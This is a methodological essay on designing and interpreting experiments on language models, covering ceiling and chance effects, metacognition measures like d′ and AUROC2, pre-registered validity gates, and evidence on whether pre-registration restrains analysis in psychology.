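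Readers also need the number of exclusions in each condition, since a low overall rate can hide an imbalance. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, only 3.1% of responses were unreadable. But for one model, the rate was 4.74% in the neutral condition and 2.37% with one of the names that hinted at the user's identity, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The researchers calculated that the missing answers could have changed the comparison between names by at most about $140 in rent, while the study's main finding was a $700 effect.

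Finally, researchers should publish the results with and without the exclusions, and say beforehand which analysis is the main one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report changes to their own activations, does this for unreadable reports. The main analysis drops each unreadable report and its paired trial, and a second analysis counts it as a report of no change. If the two disagree, the result depends on how unreadable reports are interpreted, and more trials of the same kind won't settle that.

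## Why scores at ceiling or chance say little

An experiment can keep every response and still fail to test its hypothesis, because the task was too easy or too hard for the model. Suppose researchers add an instruction that helps two models equally. Without it, a weak model answers 50% of the questions correctly and a strong one 97%. Statisticians often measure such help in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For an accuracy of *p*,

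log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In log-odds, the weak model starts at 0 and the strong one at 3.48. If the instruction adds 0.5 to each, the weak model's score rises by 12.2 percentage points to 62.2%, and the strong model's rises by 1.2 points to 98.2%.

The smaller gain is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs about

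*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent trials. That is about 250 for the weak model and 2,760 for the strong one. Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, which makes the sum in brackets ten times smaller, but the squared difference under it is more than 100 times smaller. The extra trials would be cheap to run. But repeated answers to one question add little information, so the researchers would need thousands of different questions.

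### Effects that seem to spare strong models

With 250 questions per condition, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in the weak model and a 13% chance in the strong one. About 69% of such experiments would detect the gain in the weak model only, and the researchers could easily conclude that the instruction does nothing for strong models. Comparing the two gains directly doesn't prevent this mistake. With 500 questions per condition, they would typically find that the weak model gained significantly more points (p < 0.001), and more questions would only make the interaction look more certain.

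Psychologists have had this problem in studies of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Some experiments suggested that a harder first target makes the blink worse, while others found no such effect. According to *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, the scores for easy and hard first targets converged close to 100% in every experiment that found the effect and in none of the others.

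Whether the instruction helps the two models equally depends on the scale:

| Measure of the gain | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of errors removed | 24% | 39% |

The strong model benefits more when the benefit is measured as the share of errors removed. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* explains that changing the scale can remove an interaction if the effect differs in size but not in direction, and suggests repeating the analysis on several plausible scales. If the instruction helped one model and harmed the other, no reasonable change of scale would remove the difference.

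Analysing results in log-odds doesn't fully remove ceiling effects. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) gave models matched mathematics problems in 15 languages and found that larger models have a smaller gap between languages with a lot of online text and languages with little. The analysis used log-odds, but a ceiling could still produce part of such a narrowing if a few answers are always marked wrong because of formatting or faulty questions. Accuracy then levels off below 100%, and a model that has reached that level can't score higher on any scale.

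A ceiling can also make random changes look like a consistent drop, because a score near the top has more room to fall than to rise. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a possible case, in which model judges gave lower scores under the anchoring condition on a scale with a maximum of 5. Scores away from the ceiling still fell by 0.227 on average (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a contribution.

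Ceiling scores can also hide losses. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, warns that if healthy people score at the ceiling soon after learning, researchers may underestimate how much they later forget. Someone who knows a list far better than the test requires can forget a good deal and still get full marks. Large losses can still show, as when correctness dropped in the persona study that had demoted it as a measure.

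### What a score at chance leaves open

Scores also bunch together at the bottom of the scale. A common model of multiple-choice tests, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models, is

accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *c* is the chance level and *x* is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the question. With four options and *c* at 25%, raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 lifts accuracy from 62.5% to 71.7%. Raising it from −3 to −2.5 lifts accuracy only from 28.6% to 30.7%.

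A score at chance is also hard to interpret. If a model scores at chance when asked which of its activations researchers have changed, it may have no access to them, or it may not have understood the question. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and running more trials won't help.

A simpler check on the same trials can help. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models can tell words they were given from words they generated themselves. The model either copied the second word of a pair or saw only the first word and supplied the second. It then labeled the second word "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

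When the steps came in separate turns, Gemma 3 12B was right about only 47.9% of the external words. It copied 129 of the 144 words correctly but identified the source of only 53.5% of those, so its main difficulty was judging the source. When all the steps came in one message, the problem was copying, since it copied only 53 words correctly but identified the source of all 53. Without the copying check, researchers could have mistaken these two problems for the same weakness.

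### Finding the real chance level

With *k* options, researchers usually take the chance level to be 1/*k*. This is right if each option is the correct answer equally often, whatever the model's preferences. Otherwise, the expected score of a model that ignores the question is

Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the share of questions whose correct answer is option *i*, and *r*ᵢ is how often the model picks it. Suppose B is correct on 40% of four-option questions, and A, C and D on 20% each. A model that picks B 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would score 34% without reading anything. On 200 questions, that would look significantly better than 25% (p = 0.003). If it preferred A instead, it would score 22%.

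Researchers can avoid this by balancing the correct answers, or estimate the chance level by shuffling the answer key many times and rescoring. But neither method reveals every shortcut, such as picking the longer answer when correct answers tend to be longer. A control run with nothing to detect, like Rubin and colleagues' run without an injection, is also a useful check.

The difference is especially large in tests of self-knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. They counted how often "yes" went with a right answer and "no" with a wrong one. With two possible replies, 50% may seem to be the chance level, but a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly can get 90% agreement by always saying yes. The formula gives the agreement to expect if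 each model had said yes just as often, but at random:

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Says yes | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

Gemini's 90.7% is the highest score, but random replies would score only 1.1 points lower. All three models would have scored higher by always answering yes, even though their actual replies contained some information about their knowledge.

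A preference for one answer can also look like a difference between conditions. In a second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues tested the models only after they had seen a whole list of words. Without feedback, the models were right about 76.3% of the external words and 38.5% of the internal ones, which Ranjan and colleagues describe as an advantage for external words. But the test had equal numbers of each kind, so the gap between the two accuracies must equal 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the share of "external" answers. Here *r* was 68.9%, and a model that ignored the words but answered "external" that often would show the same gap. The evidence that the models could distinguish the sources is their average accuracy of 57.4%, only a little above 50%.

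### Measuring whether a model knows when it is right

A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates ability from preference. In Ranjan and colleagues' task, a hit is an internal word that the model calls internal, and a false alarm is an external word that it calls internal. Then

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A model that says "internal" for 84% of internal words and 16% of external ones has a d′ of about 2. If it says "internal" for 84% of both, its d′ is 0. Park and colleagues used a version of d′ in which a hit is saying yes about a question the model got right. Claude scored 0.95, GPT 0.94 and Gemini 0.68, the reverse of their order by raw agreement.

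To test self-knowledge in more detail, researchers have the model rate its confidence in each answer. They then compare every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC2 = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

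AUROC2 tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if self-knowledge stays the same. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why with the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. This person is right only by chance, so they can't know which answers are right, however good their self-knowledge is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared easy and hard versions of tasks in three human datasets. AUROC2 was higher on the easy versions by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, a very large effect.

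Another measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ shows how much of the information behind the answers also reaches the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means 30% is lost. In Rahnev's comparison, the ratio was only 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easy versions.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested three models on three two-choice tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC2 when judging whether a text was positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when telling speech from writing, but DeepSeek had the lower ratio. Its AUROC2 was higher because its task was easier for it.

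The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes unstable as d′ approaches zero, because even a small error in meta-d′ is then large relative to d′. With a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6, an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ moves the ratio from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9. With a d′ of 0.2 and a meta-d′ of 0.16, the same error moves it from 0.8 to −0.2 or 1.8. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) simulated pairs of identical experiments to test how consistent the ratio is between them. With 250 trials and 60% of answers correct, the ratios from the two experiments correlated at 0.2. With 400 to 600 trials and 80% correct, the correlation was about 0.8.

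The ratio also needs a task with two possible answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had registered hypotheses about the ratio for models answering open-ended trivia questions. These have no two-way choice for calculating d′, and treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli therefore switched to the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. This replacement is sensible, but it also fails for a model that makes no mistakes, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

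### When a model makes no mistakes

If every answer is right, AUROC2 has no wrong answers to compare them with, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened with gpt-5.5 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026). Nazzal wrote short descriptions of invented patients and asked five models whether Alzheimer-type decline or depression was the better explanation. Gpt-5.5 got all 108 scored cases right, so its AUROC2 was undefined. The other models had AUROC2 scores of 0.919 (gpt-5), 0.873 (gpt-4.1-nano), 0.786 (gpt-4.1-mini) and 0.644 (gpt-5-nano).

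Nazzal concludes that stronger models don't necessarily have more informative confidence. The evidence is thin, because gpt-4.1-mini made only four mistakes and gpt-5 only six. The standard error of gpt-4.1-mini's AUROC2 is therefore roughly 0.09, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two models' scores. An AUROC2 from a model near the ceiling can be nearly as uninformative as an undefined one, but the problem is easier to overlook because the value looks like an ordinary result.

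Perfect scores cause a different problem for d′, because *z*(1) is infinite and *z*(0) is minus infinity. To keep d′ finite, researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. GPT-4.1-nano recognised 47 of 54 Alzheimer-type cases and never mistook a depression case for one. After the correction, its false-alarm rate is 0.5/55, or 0.009, and its d′ is 3.46. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, d′ would be 4.24. Nazzal reports a meta-d′ of 1.07 and a ratio of 0.31, as an exploratory result. With the larger d′ and the same meta-d′, the ratio would be 0.25, so the model's apparent lack of self-knowledge depends partly on how many cases Nazzal ran.

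The correction is another choice to fix in advance, and it is easy to forget. *Knowing that you know that you know?* reports an experiment on people. Its pre-registration specified the ratio but not the correction, so the researchers chose one at the analysis stage, following their lab's usual rule, and disclosed this.

In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, all six models identified every internal word correctly in both formats. The task was easy because the word the model had just produced was still in its context. The corrected hit rate was therefore about 0.997 in all 12 combinations of model and format, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. Ranjan and colleagues calculated AUROC2 from the external words alone, but it was still undefined in five combinations, because the model was right about every external word in four of them and always gave the same confidence in the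 fifth.

The second experiment was harder, and no model reached the ceiling overall. Even so, Ranjan and colleagues couldn't calculate their measure of self-knowledge, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness, in about 5,190 of 9,600 cases. They calculated it separately for each session and kind of word, and a session tested only five or ten words of each kind. When there are five words, a model that is right 80% of the time will get them all right in about a third of sessions, leaving no wrong answers to compare. The losses were also uneven, and one version of Gemma 3 27B contributed no results for internal words without feedback, mostly because it got all of those words wrong. The average therefore describes only the sessions that contained both right and wrong answers and some variation in confidence.

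### Harder questions and other remedies

If scores are at ceiling, researchers can ask harder questions. For the ratio, Guggenmos recommends aiming for about 80% correct and using at least 400 trials. Researchers can adjust the difficulty in a pilot, but they should not keep only the questions that the model got wrong. Some of those mistakes happened by chance, so the model will do better the next time even without help, and researchers have to measure the baseline again. Harder questions can also change what the experiment measures. For example, lengthening the text in a test of introspection may turn it into a test of memory.

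*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) proposes choosing questions to suit each model and estimating its ability on a common scale. This could delay when strong models all score alike, but it requires good estimates of each question's difficulty, and models no longer answer the same questions.

Another option is to include a range of difficulties, so that each model gets at least some questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Mixing difficulties can inflate measures of self-knowledge, however. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones correctly, and always states 90% confidence on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group, yet its AUROC2 over all 200 questions is 0.75. Researchers can avoid this by calculating AUROC2 within each level of difficulty, but they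 then need enough mistakes at every level.

Continuous measures can reveal changes that right-or-wrong scoring misses. GPT-5.5's confidence varied with the strength of the evidence even though all its answers were correct. But without any wrong answers, this result doesn't show that its confidence would have been lower when it was wrong. Confidence ratings can also reach a ceiling. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3% of the ratings were 10 out of 10, and confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where the ratings varied more. The probability that a model assigns to its answer is a finer measure, but not every company makes it available, and it partly reflects how fluent the wording is.

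More trials can also make up for a shortage of mistakes. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences per model on the task where d′ exceeded 3 (a d′ of 3 corresponds to about 93% accuracy for a model with no preference between the answers). Because so many trials can make trivial differences statistically significant, they called a difference in AUROC2 negligible if its whole confidence interval lay within 0.05 of zero, and inconclusive if the interval crossed that limit. On two of the three tasks, the difference between GPT-5 and Mistral was statistically significant but negligible.

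An equivalence test like this is better than treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, but it can mislead when scores are near the ceiling. Suppose researchers decide that a change of less than three percentage points is negligible, then test the strong model that improves from 97% to 98.2%. With 500 questions per condition, a typical 90% confidence interval would run from −0.4 to 2.8 points, and they would declare the effect negligible. But no improvement from 97% could have exceeded three points, so the margin has to be small compared with the room for improvement above the baseline.

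Arguments about ceilings are hard to settle once the results are known. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute over a 2008 study in which people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and a critic attributed this to a ceiling effect because many participants in both groups had given the maximum rating. Other researchers analysed the ceiling in different ways, and some concluded that it could not explain the failure to replicate. There would have been less to argue about if the replication's plan had stated how many maximum ratings would make the hypothesis impossible to evaluate.

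## Declaring a hypothesis not evaluable

Researchers can settle in advance what would make a hypothesis impossible to evaluate by registering validity gates, which are checks with a fixed threshold that the experiment must pass before anyone tests the hypothesis. If the experiment fails a gate, the verdict is "not evaluable", meaning that the data cannot count for or against the hypothesis. Salomon and colleagues reached this verdict for one of their hypotheses about personas.

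### The order of the questions

In the pelican experiment, researchers would ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no":

| Question | Example of a "no" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run go as registered? | A bug left the slot-machine sentence out of half the prompts | Not evaluable: invalid run |
| Did the model and the measuring method pass their gates? | The model's estimate is wrong even when the prompt states the pelican's weight | Not evaluable: failed gate |
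| Is there enough data? | Only 12 of the 40 questions produced usable answers | Not evaluable: insufficient data |
| Did the hypothesis pass its test? | The number shifted the estimates by less than the plan required | Not supported |

The prompt that states the pelican's weight is a positive control, which tests the method on an effect that should certainly be there. If even the stated weight doesn't affect the model's answer, the model may not be using that part of the prompt at all, so the lack of an effect from the slot machine would not be evidence for or against anchoring.

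A null result counts against a hypothesis only if the experiment would probably have detected the effect. By Bayes' rule, a non-significant result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by

(1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

where power is the chance of a significant result if the effect is real. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the factor is 0.20/0.95, so the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were. A method that cannot detect the effect gives a significant result 5% of the time whether or not the effect exists. The factor is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the odds don't change at all.

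*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how a failed check can look like a null result. The study asked whether models work out intermediate values before they answer arithmetic problems. As a sanity check, a probe had to use the activations at the end of the prompt to identify a digit copied from the question. It was right 40.8% of the time, exactly what it would have scored by always naming the most common of the ten possible digits. Merin therefore declared the result unscorable. In a later experiment with the same model, Merin compared prompts that differed only in one digit, and a probe trained on these comparisons identified the digit correctly 92% to 97% of the time. The information had been in the activations all along, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first probe's failure that it was missing.

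Merin also has a verdict of "unclear" for results that fall between the thresholds for yes and no. Unlike an unscorable result, an unclear one comes from a test that worked.

### A plan that put validity first

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, registered this order of verdicts. Panossian gave two OpenAI models short accounts of psychological theories and had them turn each account into a small program of equations. Some accounts were in connected prose, and others presented the same content as labelled instructions about what to hold fixed, what to change and which way the result should move. Panossian predicted that the instructions would make the two models' programs behave more alike, both when one input changed and when two changed together.

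Under the plan, each of these two hypotheses had to pass 13 validity gates before its result could count. Panossian explains that a corrupted run can produce "numbers that look like a null result and carry none of its meaning". The plan also specified the sentence to publish for each verdict, and the one for an invalid run ended with the statement that no confirmatory conclusion followed.

The hypothesis about single inputs passed all 13 gates but met only 7 of its 54 criteria for support. The hypothesis about pairs of inputs failed one gate, which required every program to run at the first attempt. Three of the 640 runs timed out while checking stored timestamp files, before they read any data for the experiment, and Panossian repeated them. The software recorded the verdict "invalid" because the plan required every gate to pass. Panossian instead reported "not supported", arguing that the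 failed gate counts attempts and does not check the data.

That is probably right about the data, because the repeated runs gave identical results when Panossian ran them again. But the plan put validity first so that nobody would decide whether a fault was serious after seeing the results. The decision also kept the study's one strong positive result (p = 0.0013 in one of two registered analyses), which came from the hypothesis with the failed gate. Keeping that result did not change the overall conclusion, which required support for both hypotheses. Researchers can avoid this problem by gating only on faults that should void a run, and by registering how many times they may retry after a technical failure. Panossian recommends such a retry rule for future versions.

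The 13 gates also did not include a positive control. They mostly checked that the run and its records were intact, so, as Panossian acknowledges, they could not show whether the experiment was able to detect the predicted effect. It may not have been, because at least 68% of the changes measured in every output were exactly zero, which left little variation to compare. The null result for single inputs is therefore weaker evidence than one might assume from the 13 passed gates.

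### Looking for the path not taken

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Each problem describes a small maze in words. Two first moves, A and B, lead along separate branches to different rewards, and the model answers with a single letter. Sion applied a probe to the model's activations just before the answer and tried to identify which of six candidates was the second stop on the rejected branch.

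The target was originally the last stop on that branch. In an audit of 300 pilot mazes, that stop always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a method could have found it without following any path. Sion changed the target before studying any activations.

The first gate tested whether the model could tell which branch was better. If it couldn't, there would be little reason to expect it to represent either one. Sion required at least 70% correct choices in mazes two steps deep. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 9 of 16 (56%), so Sion stopped studying that model and screened three larger ones. Qwen3-32B (61%) and OLMo-3.1-32B (55%) failed, while Gemma-4-31B got all 40 right. Gemma also passed a second check on new mazes, with 60 of 60 correct at two steps and 48 of 60 at four steps, the depth used in the main test.

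The next gate was a minimum amount of data. The test used pairs of mazes that differed in the rejected branch, and a pair counted only if Gemma chose correctly in both. Under the plan, the verdict would be "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs counted, or if they came from fewer than 100 families of related mazes. Sion opened the sealed test set once and found 293 qualifying pairs from 200 families, enough to pass.

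The probe succeeded on a pair only if it identified the right stop in both mazes, which independent guesses would do 1 time in 36 (0.028). The plan required it to beat four baselines. The probe scored 0.020, or about six pairs out of 293. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without following any path, scored 0.195, or about 57 pairs. The probe beat only one baseline, which scored zero, so the hypothesis was not met.

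Sion then investigated why and found that the probe could not identify even names printed in the prompt, such as the first stop on the chosen branch, which a simple text-based method found easily. The plan had gates for the model and the amount of data but none for the probe. With one, the verdict would have been "not evaluable". Sion kept the registered verdict but described it as a failure of the measurement, which does not show that Gemma lacks the representation. That seems right, since changing the verdict afterwards would let researchers withdraw any failed prediction.

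A success would have been hard to interpret too. Each maze had only two stops at the second level, so knowing the chosen one was enough to identify the other. With a better probe, Sion reached 0.688 on the development data, but a method that identified the chosen stop and then picked the unchosen one reached 0.818. Even a high score could therefore have come from information about the chosen path. Sion had already written a new confirmatory plan and suspended it for this reason.

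In the redesigned mazes, the rejected branch forks, with one fork leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two forks swap roles between the mazes of a pair while the chosen path stays the same, which rules out the elimination trick. An uninformed probe is right in both mazes half the time if its two predictions are always opposite. Sion had at first assumed 25%, and in simulations with nothing to find, the original rule for success was met every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the data.

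This time the probe also had to pass a gate by identifying the first stop on the chosen path, out of 12 candidates, at least 80% of the time. It scored 39.9%, so Sion called its chance-level score on the rejected path (47.9%, where guessing gives 50%) inconclusive. Sion then added mazes and used only the positive control to choose a different layer of the model. The probe now passed with 88.6%. It also identified the chosen path's continuation 75.6% of the time, but it got the rejected path right only 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18).

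The second null result is more informative than the first because the same kind of probe could detect similar facts about the chosen path. But that positive control was a strong signal, so the probe might still miss a weak one. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points. A null result would have reduced the odds of that effect by only about a third, and Sion decided not to run the test. The result for the rejected path therefore remains exploratory.

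### How often a gate is wrong

A gate can let through a model that is only guessing, or stop one that is good enough. If a model has a true accuracy of *p*, and the gate requires at least *c* correct answers in *n* independent trials, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from *c* to *n*

A 70% threshold on 16 trials requires 12 correct answers, since 11 would be only 69%. The table shows how often models of different ability would pass a 70% gate on a task with two options:

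| Trials | Correct answers needed | Guesser (50%) | True accuracy 60% | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 17% | 45% | 80% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 13% | 58% | 96% |
| 100 | 70 | under 0.01% | 2.5% | 55% | 99% |

With 16 trials, the gate excludes nearly all models that are guessing, but it also excludes one in five models whose true accuracy is 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 9 or lower about 18% of the time, so Qwen3-4B's result doesn't prove that its true accuracy was below the threshold. Qwen3-4B also performed near chance in deeper mazes, which strengthens the case for stopping. When a model answers in seconds, there is little reason not to run more trials and reduce these error rates.

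A model whose true accuracy is right at the threshold will pass about half the time, however many trials the test has. The threshold should therefore be well above chance accuracy and well below the accuracy of the models that researchers want to keep.

Screening several models also raises the chance that at least one passes by guessing. If four models all guessed, at least one would pass the 16-trial gate 14% of the time. Gemma's 40 correct answers out of 40 rule this out, but a model that barely passed after three others failed would need a second check on new items.

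### Gates with other purposes

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, registered a condition for interpreting a fairness test that they have not yet run on any model. The test measures whether models rely on stereotypes about groups in Iraq. In one example, a student from Karbala and a student from Dhi Qar apply for a scholarship, one of their files is late, and the model has to say whose. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Each question has a second version that includes a decisive fact, such as a log showing that the student from Dhi Qar submitted on time. If a model answers fewer than 80% of these second versions correctly, its result on stereotypes is "uninterpretable". The idea is that a model that can't use a plain fact may name the wrong student for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

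This gate could exclude the most prejudiced models. The decisive fact agrees with the stereotype in half the twins and contradicts it in the other half. A model that always picked the stereotyped person would get 50% of the twins right and fail the gate, so its result would be "uninterpretable" even though it was as biased as the test allows. A gate should not depend on the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Researchers could fix this one by scoring the two kinds of twins separately. Errors on both kinds would suggest incompetence, while errors mainly where the fact contradicts the stereotype would be evidence of bias.

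The protocol also shows why the gate has to count the answers that enter the test, since a minimum number of questions may not ensure enough data. Its main test, of whether more than half of a model's choices follow the stereotype, uses only the answers in which the model names a person. If a model names someone in 30 of 60 ambiguous questions, the test has 80% power only if at least 72% of the model's choices follow the stereotype. If the model names someone just four times, the result can't be significant at the 5% level, because even four stereotyped choices out of four give a p-value of 0.0625.

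A registered if-then rule lets researchers adjust an experiment that is too hard or too easy instead of abandoning it. In Vaccaro's example, they add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

The 20% floor suits open questions, where guessing scores close to zero. On a test with four options and 100 questions, guessing would reach that floor about 90% of the time, so the floor has to be set above chance. The upper limit depends on what the researchers are measuring. Gemma's perfect score on two-step mazes would have exceeded the 90% limit, but the experiment was still usable because the hypothesis was about the probe's accuracy, not Gemma's. If Sion had been testing whether a hint improved Gemma's choices, the same score would have made the experiment useless.

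### Whether gates become excuses

A researcher who dislikes a result can usually find a flaw in the experiment, and may prefer to call the hypothesis "not evaluable" than to admit that the prediction failed. Registering the gates in advance limits this, provided that they apply to welcome results too. The researcher should publish both the gate's score and the blocked result so that readers can judge whether the gate was reasonable.

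An advocate could also keep building new instruments and blame every failure on the latest one. Sion argues that a null result from a sufficiently sensitive and powerful test must be allowed to count against a specific hypothesis. For that, researchers need to specify in the plan how many attempts they will make and which result would end the search.

Gates can change a researcher's conclusions, as one did in Merin's work. One test checks whether a value inside the model changes when a problem switches from addition to subtraction, as it should if the model is calculating. The first version failed its positive control because it could not confirm the calculation even just before the model wrote the correct value. Merin replaced it, checked the new version on fresh controls, and rescored the earlier results. One conclusion, that a value did not follow the operation, would have stood as a negative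 finding without the positive control, but it became "unclear".

Merin also had to validate the replacement test on models that could do the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78%, just below the 80% gate, so its result was unscorable. Qwen2.5-3B failed in a pilot, and Mistral-7B then passed. Merin discloses choosing Mistral-7B after seeing the first controls' results. A researcher could keep swapping models until the method worked, but that risk is modest here because Merin had already fixed the test's calculations and the gate measured arithmetic rather than the test's success. Listing the substitute models in the plan would prevent such swapping.

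Registering a threshold is useful partly because it settles borderline cases without an argument, since no principle makes 80% the right threshold and 78% the wrong one. In another of Merin's experiments, the code mistakenly applied an accuracy gate of 90% instead of the registered 50%. The model solved about 76% of the problems, so its results counted only under the 50% gate. Merin corrected the error after the first run. Without the registered figure, this change would have looked like an attempt to rescue the results.

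### What a passed gate covers

Screening narrows the claim to models like those that passed. Sion's results concern one model out of four, so they can't show whether language models in general represent the paths they reject. Models that fail may differ in the way that matters, for example by choosing a branch without following either path to its end. Researchers should report how many models they screened and how each one scored. Low scores are also findings, such as those of two models with 32 billion parameters that did little better than chance in a two-step maze.

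Passing a gate on easy items may not justify a test on hard ones. Gemma's accuracy fell from 100% in two-step mazes to 80% in four-step mazes. With two options, a model that solved 60% of the mazes and guessed the rest would score 80%. A quarter of its correct choices would then be lucky, and in those mazes it might have no representation of either path for a probe to find. Sion checked Gemma at four steps before the main test, but removing the mazes Gemma got wrong does not remove the lucky guesses.

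Positive controls have the same limitation. Merin tested whether models use an internal value by replacing the part of the activations that carries it and checking whether the answer changes. The method worked well on questions such as "What is the capital of the country where this city is located?", where swapping the unwritten country changed the answer in 79% of pairs. For some arithmetic problems, however, Merin had to use a restricted version that left much of the value's signal in place. To check that version, Merin applied a similar one to five small models trained to depend on a hidden value, and it detected the value's use in only three. In a fourth it returned "not used", although the unrestricted version changed that model's answer in 97% of pairs. Merin concluded that the corresponding null results for arithmetic are weak evidence about whether the models use the value, even though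 the method had easily passed its first positive control.

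## Whether pre-registration restrains analysis in research on people

A registered plan restrains researchers only if it settles the choices that matter and they follow it. Most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from psychology. If registration limits flexible analysis, registered studies should have fewer positive results (those that support the hypothesis) and smaller effects than unregistered ones.

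### Registered reports

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found the largest difference. The first hypothesis tested in each paper was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

The 96% is too high to be the success rate of all the tests that psychologists run. If a share *h* of hypotheses is true and studies have power *w*, the expected share of positive results is

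*hw* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

With 80% power, this is 80% even if every hypothesis is true. The 44% is much easier to believe, since it would follow if about half the hypotheses were true. (Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which raises both figures somewhat.)

With a registered report, however, a journal also has the plan reviewed before the researchers collect any data, may ask for changes, and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Ordinary registration includes neither review nor a promise of publication, so we can't attribute the 44% to registration alone. Selective publication could even produce the whole gap. Suppose that researchers run 100 studies without p-hacking and 44 get positive results. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the other 56, then 96% of the published studies are positive. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses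 they already doubt.

### Ordinary registration

Two other comparisons mixed registered reports with ordinary registrations. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect, measured as a correlation, of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in unregistered ones. Among the registered studies, registered reports had a mean effect of 0.18 and ordinary registrations 0.22, so the registered reports don't explain the small effects. But Schäfer and Schwarz drew the unregistered papers at random from across psychology, and registration may be more common in fields where effects are small. Toth and colleagues, whose study van den Akker and colleagues also summarise, instead took their unregistered studies from the same papers and journals as the registered ones.

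Van den Akker and colleagues made the closest comparison. They took 193 studies that had earned a badge or a prize for registration, leaving out registered reports, and paired each with an unregistered paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They had predicted smaller effects and more null results in the registered studies but found neither, though people sometimes cite the result as showing both. The average effect was 0.29 with registration and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.175), and the share of positive results was practically the same.

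| Comparison | Kind of registration | Results counted | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
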